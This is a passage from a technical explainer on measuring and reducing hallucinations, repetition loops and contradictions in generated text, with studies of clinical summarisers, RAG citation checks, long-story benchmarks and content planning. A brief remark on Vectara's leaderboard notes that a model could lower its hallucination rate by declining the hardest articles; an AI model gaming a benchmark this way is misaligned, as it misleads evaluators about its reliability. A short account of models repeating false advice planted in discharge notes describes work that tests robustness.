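Suppose the reference is "Northfield came from behind to beat Harbour City 98–91, and Petrie scored 27 points". As single words, "81" and "third" get no credit because neither is in the reference or the table. "Lund" gets full credit because the name is in the table, although leaving out Petrie lowers recall somewhat. "Led" gets no credit, but neither would the correct word, "trailed".

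PARENT is better at comparing systems than at checking a single text. This table shows the correlation between three measures and human preferences for generated biographies, where 1 is perfect. ROUGE, like BLEU, compares the text only with the reference.

| Measure | Four different kinds of system | 13 versions of one system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 |

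Because ROUGE's figure is negative, a developer who used it to tune a system would tend to choose worse versions. But when people chose between two individual texts, PARENT's scores matched their choice only 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

An entailment check needs no reference and uses a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, first use templates to turn the data into simple sentences, such as "Petrie scored 27 points for Northfield". They then run the classifier in both directions. The text contains a hallucination if the data does not entail it, and it omits a fact if it does not entail the data sentence stating that fact. The Northfield paragraph would fail in both directions because it contains false statements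 and omits Petrie.

A language model can also act as a judge and list the errors. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) prompts the judge to quote each error, give a reason and assign a type. In one example, the judge marks "Indian" as not checkable because the data does not give the actor's nationality. This output is more useful to a developer than a single verdict because it locates each error.

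The next table shows which of the four errors each method can detect in principle.

| Error | Human markers | Fact extraction | PARENT | Entailment or model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lund | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| led | Yes, but one reader may miss it | No | No | Only if it compares 45 with 52 |
| third win in a row | Yes, if false or not checkable | No | Yes | Yes, even if true |

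An invented reason is harder to detect than any of these. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a simulated patient record whose summary attributed a decision to increase diabetes medication to "worsening control". The dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown worsening control had not yet taken place. Checking names and numbers would miss this error because the summary reports the drug decision correctly.

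*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that entailment classifiers and model judges also struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. It proposes FaithJudge, which gives a model judge several other models' summaries of the same source, with the errors marked by people. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), this brings the judge's verdicts much closer to human ones. The method suits a fixed test set, but using it on live output would require people to mark summaries of every new document first.

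### Retrieval and citation

Few questions come with a table, so the system often has to find its own source. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, usually works as follows:

1. Split the documents into short passages and index them.
2. Compare the question with the passages, by shared words or by similarity in meaning, and take the closest few.
3. Put these passages in the prompt, each with a label.
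4. Instruct the model to answer only from the passages, to cite a label for each claim, and to abstain if they do not contain the answer.
5. Check that each cited passage supports the claim.

Suppose a user searches an archive of match reports to find out how many points Petrie scored against Harbour City. The search returns the report of the game above as passage 2, and the model answers "27", citing that passage. This answer can go wrong in several ways, and the citation check catches only some of them.

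The search may return the wrong passage. If it finds last season's report, in which Petrie scored 19, the model will answer "19" with a citation that supports it. That figure is faithful to its source but does not answer the question. The remedy is to improve the search, for instance by filtering reports by date, since no change to the model's writing would help.

A passage may also never reach the model. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summarising tool that Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, provided to UC San Diego Health. The tool read only discharge summaries and the notes of emergency and outpatient physicians, so it could not report anything that only a nurse had recorded. It used an early version of GPT-4, with a limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output together. Current models can read far more,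 but a developer still has to decide which notes to supply.

A model given the right passage may still rely on what it learned in training instead. If it learned that Petrie plays for another club, it may name that club rather than Northfield. ChatGPT's errors in the 2023 study fit this explanation. Its most common error was making statements incompatible with the data when the data described real things, but leaving information out when the data described fictional things, which it could not have learned about in training. This evidence is indirect, because the two sets of data may have differed in other ways.

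A model that follows its source closely will also repeat the source's mistakes. According to HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, researchers at Mount Sinai inserted a single piece of false advice into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries and tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which is unsafe. Several models repeated the advice as valid. A strict test of faithfulness would count these outputs as correct, so a medical system needs a separate check on the source.

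Finally, the citation may be real but fail to support the claim, as when the model cites the league table for Petrie's 27 points. This was still common in the HalluHard results discussed earlier when the models could search the web. A lawyer who uses a research tool with citations therefore has to confirm that the case exists and read the cited passage.

An automatic check of support can help, but *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows how many errors the checker itself can make. The study used retrieval to answer questions about European heart guidelines, and a checking program rejected 606 claims. People then reviewed each one:

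| Result of the review | Claims |
|---|---|
| Real hallucination | 284 |
| Mistake by the checker | 235 |
| Difference between sources | 50 |
| Different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the claims the checker rejected were real hallucinations, so counting every rejection as an error would have roughly doubled the number it had correctly caught. A single run also found only 36–41% of the real hallucinations, while three runs together found 71–80%. Running the checker several times therefore finds more hallucinations, but someone still has to separate them from the false alarms.

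### Results on summaries of supplied text

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs the best-known public test of grounded summaries. It gives each model about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and technology. The instructions forbid outside knowledge and inference. Vectara's own detector then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated:

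hallucination rate = hallucinated summaries / articles that the model summarised.

Refusals do not count towards the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by declining to summarise the hardest articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its main chart at launch included only models that summarised at least 95%.

When the current version of the test began in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which was much stronger at reasoning, was at 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, possibly because reasoning models draw more inferences, which the instructions forbid even when they are correct. Rates were higher for long and technical articles than for short and simple ones. These figures are a year old and do not cover today's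 leading models, but they are a reason not to choose a summariser by its general ability.

Vectara also sells its detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Google's FACTS benchmark raises a similar concern. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that a Google model led the ranking and that the test does not capture the messier material and time pressure of a newsroom.

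Studies in hospitals are closer to real use. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the GPT-4 summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out relevant information and 33% had no errors. Most errors were unlikely to do harm. The average score for potential harm was 0.57 out of 7, but three errors scored 4 or more, which meant they could cause permanent harm.

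In a larger study, released as a preprint at the end of August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a newer Epic summariser in a group of seven hospitals, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). They used 35 of the tool's 706 summaries to develop and validate an automatic detector. The detector split the other 671 into 40,452 short statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, an average of about seven out of 60 statements per summary.

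The headline's "twelve percent of time" is a share of statements, so it does not mean that 88% of the summaries were sound. The average summary had seven flagged statements, and the share of summaries with at least one is probably far higher than 12%. Even a low rate per statement can affect many summaries. If a summary had 60 statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that it contained an error would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Rates per statement therefore cannot be compared directly with those from Kornblith or Vectara, which are per summary.

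The detector also adds uncertainty. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of statements in its validation set. If it were as accurate on the rest, the true rate would be between about 9% and 15%. But the validation set had only 295 statements from five summaries, too few to show how the detector performs across seven hospitals.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's notes. Hospital notes repeat much information, so a small selection is not necessarily a bad one, although Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking. The tool's inconsistency is a clearer problem. When it summarised the same case again, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning, so two doctors could read noticeably different accounts of one patient.

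A doctor's review of each summary reduces the risk but does not remove it. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 physicians used a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of hospital stays. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a low potential for harm. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the physicians used the generated text in 57% of 384 discharges and that missing details were the main concern.

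Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports on a study of 100 admissions led by NYU Langone Health. Junior doctors edited AI drafts less than drafts by physicians, but senior doctors then found more errors in the AI versions. Automation bias is the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, since reviewers also leave text unchanged when they miss an error.

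### Templates and hybrid systems

Where no error is acceptable, the older method of filling in templates still has a place. A developer writes sentences with gaps, and ordinary software fills them from the table:

`{winner} beat {loser} {winner_score}–{loser_score}. They {led_or_trailed} at half-time, and {top_scorer} was their top scorer with {points} points.`

A rule compares the two half-time scores and chooses "led" or "trailed". For the Northfield game, the program writes: "Northfield beat Harbour City 98–91. They trailed at half-time, and Petrie was their top scorer with 27 points." The program cannot invent a third win in a row, because no template mentions earlier games. It can still be wrong if the table is wrong or the developer forgot a case, such as a tie at half-time. The developer can find and fix such faults by testing the rules.

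*Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2018) treats the output of a template system as the gold standard for agreement with the data on RotoWire. But someone has to write the sentences and rules for every subject, and the results can be dull. In the comparison by Dhingra and colleagues, which also asked about naturalness and informativeness, templates scored −0.19, below the human-written references at 0.20.

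A hybrid system uses ordinary software for the facts that must be exact and a language model for the rest. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how hospitals in Taiwan came to adopt one. At first, a model organised patients' vital signs for the nurses' handover notes, but it sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm every note. They considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so the system now displays the recorded vital signs directly. The model still summarises radiology and examination reports, which it seemed to do more reliably.

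A developer can apply the same idea within a sentence by having the model write a placeholder, such as `{winner_score}`, wherever a figure belongs. Software then inserts the value from the table, so the model cannot turn 91 into 81. The model could still choose the wrong placeholder or write "led" instead of "trailed", so words that depend on a comparison need a separate rule.

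## Measuring repetition, contradiction and loss of thread

A text can be original and accurate and still be incoherent. It may repeat the same words until the program stops it. It may contradict itself, as when a character's blue eyes turn green, or drift away from its subject. Fiction has no outside source that settles the colour of a character's eyes, so a checker has to compare parts of the text with each other. A simple program can find repeated words, but finding a contradiction can mean comparing sentences tens of thousands of words apart.

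### Why the likeliest text loops

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens using different decoding rules. They called a text repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table also gives perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text high probability.

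| Source of the text | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Each time a phrase recurred, the model gave a higher probability to repeating it again. Greedy decoding cannot leave this loop once repetition is the most likely continuation, but sampling can, by drawing a different token. However, sampling from all tokens sometimes draws very unlikely ones. One text generated this way included a made-up bird called the "umidauda".

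Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed repetition to the training objective as well as the decoding rule. They penalized unwanted repeats during training, and the model then repeated itself less, even under greedy decoding.

### Counting repeated n-grams

The usual measure of repetition compares a text only with itself:

repetition = 1 − different n-grams / all n-grams.

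The passage "The harbour was quiet and the ferry was late and the ferry was late and the ferry was late" has 19 words and therefore 16 four-word sequences, of which nine are distinct. Its repetition score is 1 − 9/16, or 44%. If the loop continued to 1,000 words, there would still be nine distinct sequences, and the score would be 99%. For single words the short passage scores 63%, but words such as "the" recur in any text, so longer sequences are more informative.

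A repetition score needs to be compared with scores for human writing of the same kind, because some human writing, such as a song with a chorus, also repeats itself. The score also does not detect a text that keeps making the same point in different words.

Studies that report a "loop rate" use different cut-offs. The ferry passage ends with the same five words three times, so Holtzman and colleagues would count it as a loop. If each word is one token, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) would too, because it looks for a block of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end. A third study, described next, would not, because it requires a 30-gram that appears at least 20 times.

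### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their fine-tuning data improved, but it returned with models that write long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models 60 problems from a US mathematics contest and collected 20 responses per problem at each temperature. Under greedy decoding, 76% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped, compared with 37% from a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. OpenThinker3 1.5B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

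Pipis and colleagues attribute much of this looping to imperfect learning. Suppose the teacher model takes the next logical step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A student model that cannot tell which of five possible steps is correct spreads the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. In other cases, a model makes progress, reaches a contradiction, starts again and makes the same mistake. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the small models' responses remained much longer than their teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap.

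Commercial models looped less than open ones. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary hard questions and on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Most commercial models never looped on the ordinary questions. On LoopBench, their rates ranged from 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 23.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, both with reasoning switched on, while the highest rate among open models was 62%. Most of the commercial models' loops were strings of digits, and loops of whole sentences made up less than 5% of each model's responses.

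These commercial models date from 2025, so the rates may be too high for current ones, but loops still occur. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, requests for simple lists, such as the US presidents, trigger them at a temperature of 0.7. The loops start mainly in the reasoning, which many products hide from the user, so a developer should check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

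Duan and colleagues also found that models often restate the same few ideas in different words before they begin to repeat exact sentences. Counting n-grams misses this early stage. Their detector instead monitors the model's internal activity, which requires access to the model.

### Scoring a whole text

Perplexity is a poor measure of coherence. In the table above, greedy decoding has a far lower perplexity than human writing, so choosing the lowest score would favor repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues recommend a perplexity close to that of human text. Nucleus sampling meets this standard on average, but when it continued a story about stranded whales, one continuation turned into a story about birds.

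Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, measure whether a text keeps to the same people and things from sentence to sentence. Their entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity, and records the entity's grammatical role:

| Sentence | Harbourmaster | Ferry | Engine | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harbourmaster inspected the ferry. | subject | object | – | – |
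| The ferry needed a new engine. | – | subject | object | – |
| The harbourmaster ordered the engine from Norway. | subject | – | object | other |

The columns contain eight transitions between neighbouring sentences. In two of them (25%), the entity appears in both sentences. The ferry goes from object to subject, and the engine remains an object. The method calculates the share of each kind of transition and learns from examples which patterns are typical of well-ordered texts.

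The grid can reveal when a text jumps between subjects, but it ignores what the sentences claim. For example, the ferry is the subject of every sentence in "The ferry sank in 1950. The ferry first sailed in 1960. The ferry leaves at noon today." The passage therefore looks highly coherent in the grid, even though its sentences contradict each other.

*MAUVE* (2021) compares a large collection of machine texts with a collection of human ones. A language model represents each text as a list of numbers, and a program sorts the texts into groups of similar ones. Let *P* be the distribution of human texts over the groups and *Q* that of machine texts. For each mixture *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, with λ between 0 and 1, the program plots a point with the coordinates

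e^(−*c* × KL(*Q*‖*R*)) and e^(−*c* × KL(*P*‖*R*)).

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and *c* is a constant that sets the scale. The score is the area under the curve, and it is 1 when the two distributions are identical. If human texts are split evenly between two groups and all the machine texts fall into one, the mixture at λ = 0.5 is 75% to 25%, and the two KL values are about 0.29 and 0.14. With *c* = 5, this gives a point at about (0.24, 0.49), far from the (1, 1) for identical collections.

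MAUVE can show that a model writes only one kind of text, but it cannot assess a single document. If someone changed the main character's name halfway through each of 5,000 human-written stories, every story would contradict itself. The stories would still fall into much the same groups, so the score would probably stay close to 1.

### Marking errors by type

People can mark the faults that these scores miss. The SCARECROW scheme, introduced in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), asks readers to highlight each problem, choose its type, rate its severity and explain it. It has ten types in three categories:

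| Category | Types |
|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and usage, off-prompt, redundant, self-contradiction, incoherent |
| Factual errors | Bad maths, encyclopaedic, commonsense |
| Reader issues | Needs a web search, technical jargon |

Suppose the prompt is "A ferry broke down on Friday", and a model continues: "The ferry was empty. Its 30 passengers waited on deck. They waited there, on the deck. Penguins cannot fly." A reader would mark "Its 30 passengers" as a self-contradiction, the third sentence as redundant and the last as off-prompt. A single quality score would not distinguish these faults, which need different remedies. The study also found that larger models made fewer commonsense errors but were no better at maths, a difference that an overall score would not show.

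The researchers collected about 13,000 sets of marks on 1,300 paragraphs, with ten readers for each paragraph. Several readers are necessary because one can miss many errors, as with the basketball stories discussed earlier. The share of readers who mark a passage is therefore more useful than one reader's verdict.

### Contradictions in long stories

Ten careful readers are affordable for a paragraph but rarely for a novel. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, therefore used a model as the judge in ConStory-Bench, a test with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, works as follows:

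1. Scan the story for passages that might conflict, with a separate prompt for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and style.
2. Compare the passages in pairs and label each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, quote both passages, give their positions and explain the conflict.
4. Assign one of 19 error types, such as a changed name or an abandoned plot element.

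In one story, for example, the narrator claims to have been hitchhiking for a full decade and later says "About six years". The main measure is

error density = errors / (words / 10,000).

| Model | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
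| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long and far shorter than the prompts requested. Errors rose roughly in line with length. Most models contradicted themselves more when they wrote a story from a brief idea than when they continued an existing one.

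The most common errors concerned factual details and the timeline. For most of the error types that Li and colleagues located, the original fact appeared on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story, and the contradiction 34% to 49% of the way through. For contradictions about places and dates, the gap was about 30% of the story, or 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. A checker that reads one chapter at a time would miss many of these. Confusions of narrative perspective, such as a switch from "she" to "I", had an average gap of under 5%, so a checker that compares nearby passages can find them.

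In two Qwen models, the probabilities were also more spread out in passages with errors, where entropy was 12% and 19% higher than in the text as a whole. This difference might help a developer decide which passages to check first, but it is too small to identify errors by itself.

### Stories of up to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the test to the length of a novel and found a problem with error density. When a judge read complete stories by an early version of their system, it reported these averages:

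| Story length | Contradictions reported | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The judge probably listed a smaller share of the errors in the longest stories, which would explain why those stories appear the most consistent. Wan and Chen therefore have it report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages falls in about the last 10,000 words, while using everything before that as evidence. The judge then searches a similar amount of text for errors at every story length.

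With this method, density rose with length for a system that writes each chapter from a running summary of the earlier ones. Between 10,000 and 100,000 words, it rose from 9.2 to 11.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 6.7 to 9.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. In one of the longest stories, chapter 13 gives Dr Vale's birth year as 1961. When the system rewrote the summary, the year became "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 repeated the error, giving the date as 6 February 1963.

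These densities are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Wan and Chen measured 8.0 to 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words when the two newer models wrote stories of about 10,000 words in one go. Part of the gap arises because, according to Wan and Chen, the original program counts how many of the 19 error types occur in a story, so five changed names count once. Even by that method, the newer models had densities of 5.4 and 6.2, about ten times Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The different judge and instructions are a more plausible explanation than the newer models being ten times worse.

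### How reliable the judges are

To test their judge, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The judge found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found an average of only 14%, with 66% of their reports correct. The novelists received one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so the comparison does not show that the judge is better than a careful editor. If the judge performs equally well on natural errors, the true error density is about 1.6 times the reported one (0.88/0.55).

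Wan and Chen's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions they planted, even when the two halves were about 101,000 words apart. The planted statements were conspicuous, so this result is little evidence of how well the judge detects subtle errors. The judge also falsely reported a contradiction of the type being tested in 25% of the control passages, and it assigned each planted contradiction to about four types on average. A weaker judge's detection rate fell from 93% in the shorter stories to 53% in the longer ones, so a tester who changes the judge has to repeat this check.

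Judgements of overall quality are less reliable. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared model judges with experts on reports, surveys and other outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. For pairs of creative texts, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-4o-mini matched people's preferences 51% of the time and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning, 64%.

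A written list of criteria usually helped models judge research reports. On one set of Chinese reports, it raised GPT-5.2's agreement with experts from 47% to 71%. On the structure of scientific surveys, criteria raised the same model's agreement from 42% to 72%, but adding reference material lowered it to 15%. Developers therefore have to test the exact prompt on the kind of text the model will judge.

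ConStory-Bench covers only English fiction, and its judge cannot distinguish a deliberate plot twist from a mistake. The benchmark's error rates may not apply to reports, where a changed number is more likely to matter than a shift in tone.

### Choosing a measure

1. For output of any length, run a loop detector on the answer and on any hidden reasoning. Set its cut-off using human examples of the same kind of text, so that it does not flag choruses or standard clauses.
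2. For texts of up to a few hundred words, have several people mark errors by type. Use their marks to decide which faults an automatic judge should look for.
3. For stories and reports of up to about 10,000 words, ask a model judge for contradictions one category at a time, with both passages quoted. Have a person check the quotations, and test the judge on planted errors and on clean passages.
4. For longer texts, count errors in sections of equal size, but give the judge everything that comes before each section. Check separately for plot threads or promised topics that the text never returns to.
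5. To compare decoding settings or model versions across thousands of outputs, use MAUVE and repeated n-grams, then read a sample for contradictions and drift.

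## Planning the content before writing it

The checks in the previous section find repetition and contradictions after a system has written the text. Planning is meant to prevent them. Before writing any prose, the system makes a content plan, which is an explicit list or outline of what the text will say and in what order. The plan is short, so a person or a program can check and correct it before the system writes from it. The system then has only a few facts to express in each sentence.

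### From a table to a paragraph by way of a plan

Planning and writing usually take four stages. For the invented basketball game used earlier, in which Northfield beat Harbour City, they might go as follows:

| Stage | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content selection | Which records to report | Final score 98–91; half-time score 45–52; Petrie, 27 points |
| Ordering | What comes first | Final score, half-time score, Petrie |
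| Sentence planning | Which facts share a sentence | Sentence 1: both scores. Sentence 2: Petrie |
| Wording | How to express each sentence | "Northfield beat Harbour City 98–91 after trailing 45–52 at half-time. Petrie led the team with 27 points." |

The first three stages produce the plan. A program can compare each planned item with the table, so it would reject "third win in a row", which no record supports. The plan also leaves out Lund, Harbour City's top scorer, so the writing stage is less likely to credit Lund with Petrie's points. But the writing stage can still add something not in the plan, so the finished paragraph needs its own check.

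In terms of probability, planning splits one task into two:

P(plan, text | data) = P(plan | data) × P(text | plan, data).

A developer can then test separately whether the plan contains the right facts and whether the text follows the plan.

### Plans made from data

In *Step-by-Step*, Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) used ordinary software for the plan and a neural network only for the wording. Their inputs, from the WebNLG collection, contained up to seven facts, such as John's birthplace (London) and his employer (IBM). Even these two facts allow 12 structures, depending on which fact comes first, which way round each one is stated and whether they share a sentence. The software lists every possible plan, each containing every fact exactly once. A follow-up paper, *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), calls this stage "completely verifiable".

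To choose a plan, the software multiplies four probabilities estimated from human-written texts:

1. The direction of each fact. Writers expressed the "manager" relation as "is managed by" 68% of the time.
2. The number of facts in the text that run in reverse.
3. The division of the facts into sentences, such as three, two and two for seven facts.
4. The order of the types of fact, such as a birth date after a birthplace.

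The human-written texts came without plans, so the software searched for a plan that matched each text's sentence breaks and order of names. It found one for 76% of the texts. A translation network learned from these pairs to turn each sentence's plan into words.

Moryossef then checked 440 facts in the output of this system and of a strong network that used no plan, without knowing which system had written each text.

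| | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed correctly | 417 | 360 |
| Left out | 6 | 41 |
| Worded wrongly | 17 | 39 |
| Extra facts, repeated or invented | 3 | 29 |

Crowdworkers found the two systems about equally fluent. However, listing every plan is practical only for small inputs. One example with four facts had 1,295 possible plans, and another with five had 9,460. Games in the RotoWire basketball collection typically have hundreds of records.

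For RotoWire, *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* trained a network to make the plan. A fact-extraction program read the human summaries and listed the records in the order in which they appeared, and these lists served as training plans. The planner then picks one record at a time:

P(record *j* is next) = e^(*sⱼ*) / Σ e^(*sᵢ*), summed over all records *i*,

where *sⱼ* is a learned score for how well record *j* fits after the records already chosen. Because the planner can only point to records in the table, it can choose badly but cannot invent a number.

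The paper tested the parts separately. In the table below, factual precision is the share of facts extracted from the text that match the data. The ordering score is 100 when the text gives the same facts in the same order as the human summary.

| System | Factual precision | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | 75.1% | 15.0 |
| Content selection only | 80.6% | 15.1 |
| Content planning only | 84.9% | 15.8 |
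| Both | 87.5% | 18.6 |
| Plan taken from the human summary | 89.2% | 78.5 |

A plan taken from the human summary greatly improved the ordering but raised precision by less than two points. About one in nine extracted facts was still wrong, so most of the remaining errors arose in the writing stage or in the extraction program, which was about 94% accurate. Thomson and Reiter found that this kind of measure misses most errors, so these percentages are better for comparing systems than for estimating a text's accuracy.

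Puduppully and Lapata (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, planned whole paragraphs instead of single records. Each paragraph plan names one or two players, teams or innings (in baseball) and includes all their records. To make training plans, a program matched the names in each paragraph of a human summary to the table. The planner learned to choose and order paragraph plans. A separate network, which received only the chosen plans and not the rest of the table, then wrote the text.

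They also trained the writing network without a planner, on a fixed selection of records such as those of the teams and their four best players.

| Sport | System | Factual precision | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | With a planner | 97.6% | 17.7 |
| Basketball | Without | 81.3% | 12.1 |
| Baseball | With a planner | 94.4% | 21.8 |
| Baseball | Without | 92.7% | 21.9 |

The planner helped a great deal with basketball. With baseball, its choice of facts was closer to that of human writers, but it raised precision only slightly and did not improve the ordering. The baseball collection has about five times as many examples, so the network may have learned to organise a report without an explicit plan. The fixed selection for baseball also included the scoring plays, so the planner had less left to choose.

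### Plans that the model writes as text

A news article has no table of records to point to, so a model summarizing one has to write the plan itself. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses entity chains as plans, which list the names, dates and numbers in a summary in order. For a summary of the film *Frozen*, the chain is "Frozen | Disney" for the first sentence and "Princess Anna | Kristoff | Snow Queen Elsa" for the second. During training, a program extracts the chain from each reference summary and places it in front of that summary, so the model learns to write the chain first.

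Such a chain need not match the article. In XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, fewer than a third of the training summaries contain only entities found in the article, so a model trained on them learns to plan entities that the article does not mention. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues therefore added a step in which a program deletes every planned entity that is missing from the article, and the model writes a new summary from the shortened chain.

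The table shows the share of entities in the generated summaries that also appear in the article. The first column covers articles whose reference summary has no entities from outside the article, and the second covers the rest.

| Method | No outside entities in reference | Outside entities in reference |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 80.0% | 36.1% |
| Entity chain | 75.1% | 35.7% |
| Entity chain with unsupported entities removed | 94.3% | 74.6% |

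The plan improved the results only when it was checked. Cleaner training data also helped, even without a plan. When the researchers trained the ordinary model only on summaries without outside entities, its figures rose to 88.7% and 50.1%. Human raters saw no significant difference between the methods on the first group of articles. On the second, clean training data, a chain and the check together scored 3.85 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.15 for the ordinary model.

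One example shows the limits of the check. For an article about the football club Walsall signing Luke Leahy on a two-year contract, the model planned "Liam Leahy" and "two". The program removed "Liam" and "two" because neither was in the article, even though two years was the correct length of the contract. The new summary gave only the surname but added that Leahy had joined "on a free transfer", which was not in the plan.

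Question-and-answer blueprints cover more than names. One blueprint includes the question "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" and the answer "Ford". In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) made training blueprints automatically by generating many questions about each reference summary. They discarded a question if a second model gave a different answer to it, and kept at most one question for each claim.

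The researchers fine-tuned the same base model in several ways and measured the share of summary sentences that were supported by the source, as judged by an entailment classifier.

| Method | Answers to search questions | Wikipedia introductions | TV episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5% | 56.1% | 8.4% |
| Separate models for plan and text | 61.4% | 49.7% | 1.2% |
| Whole plan, then text | 83.6% | 60.6% | 8.5% |
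| Plan and write one sentence at a time | 84.8% | 64.4% | 20.8% |
| The same, with unanswerable questions removed | 85.5% | 66.6% | 24.1% |
| The same, with one question per sentence | 85.7% | 65.4% | 24.8% |

The separate planner produced poor blueprints, and the results were worse than with no plan. Planning the whole summary first helped little with TV episodes, probably because the model could write only 512 tokens, while the plan and summary together averaged about 600 words in the training data.

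The last two rows are an ablation, a test that removes or changes part of a system to see what it contributes. In one version, a program deleted questions that the source could not answer. In the other, the model planned only one question per sentence, with no check against the source. The two did about equally well, so part of the benefit of a plan may come from writing simpler sentences.

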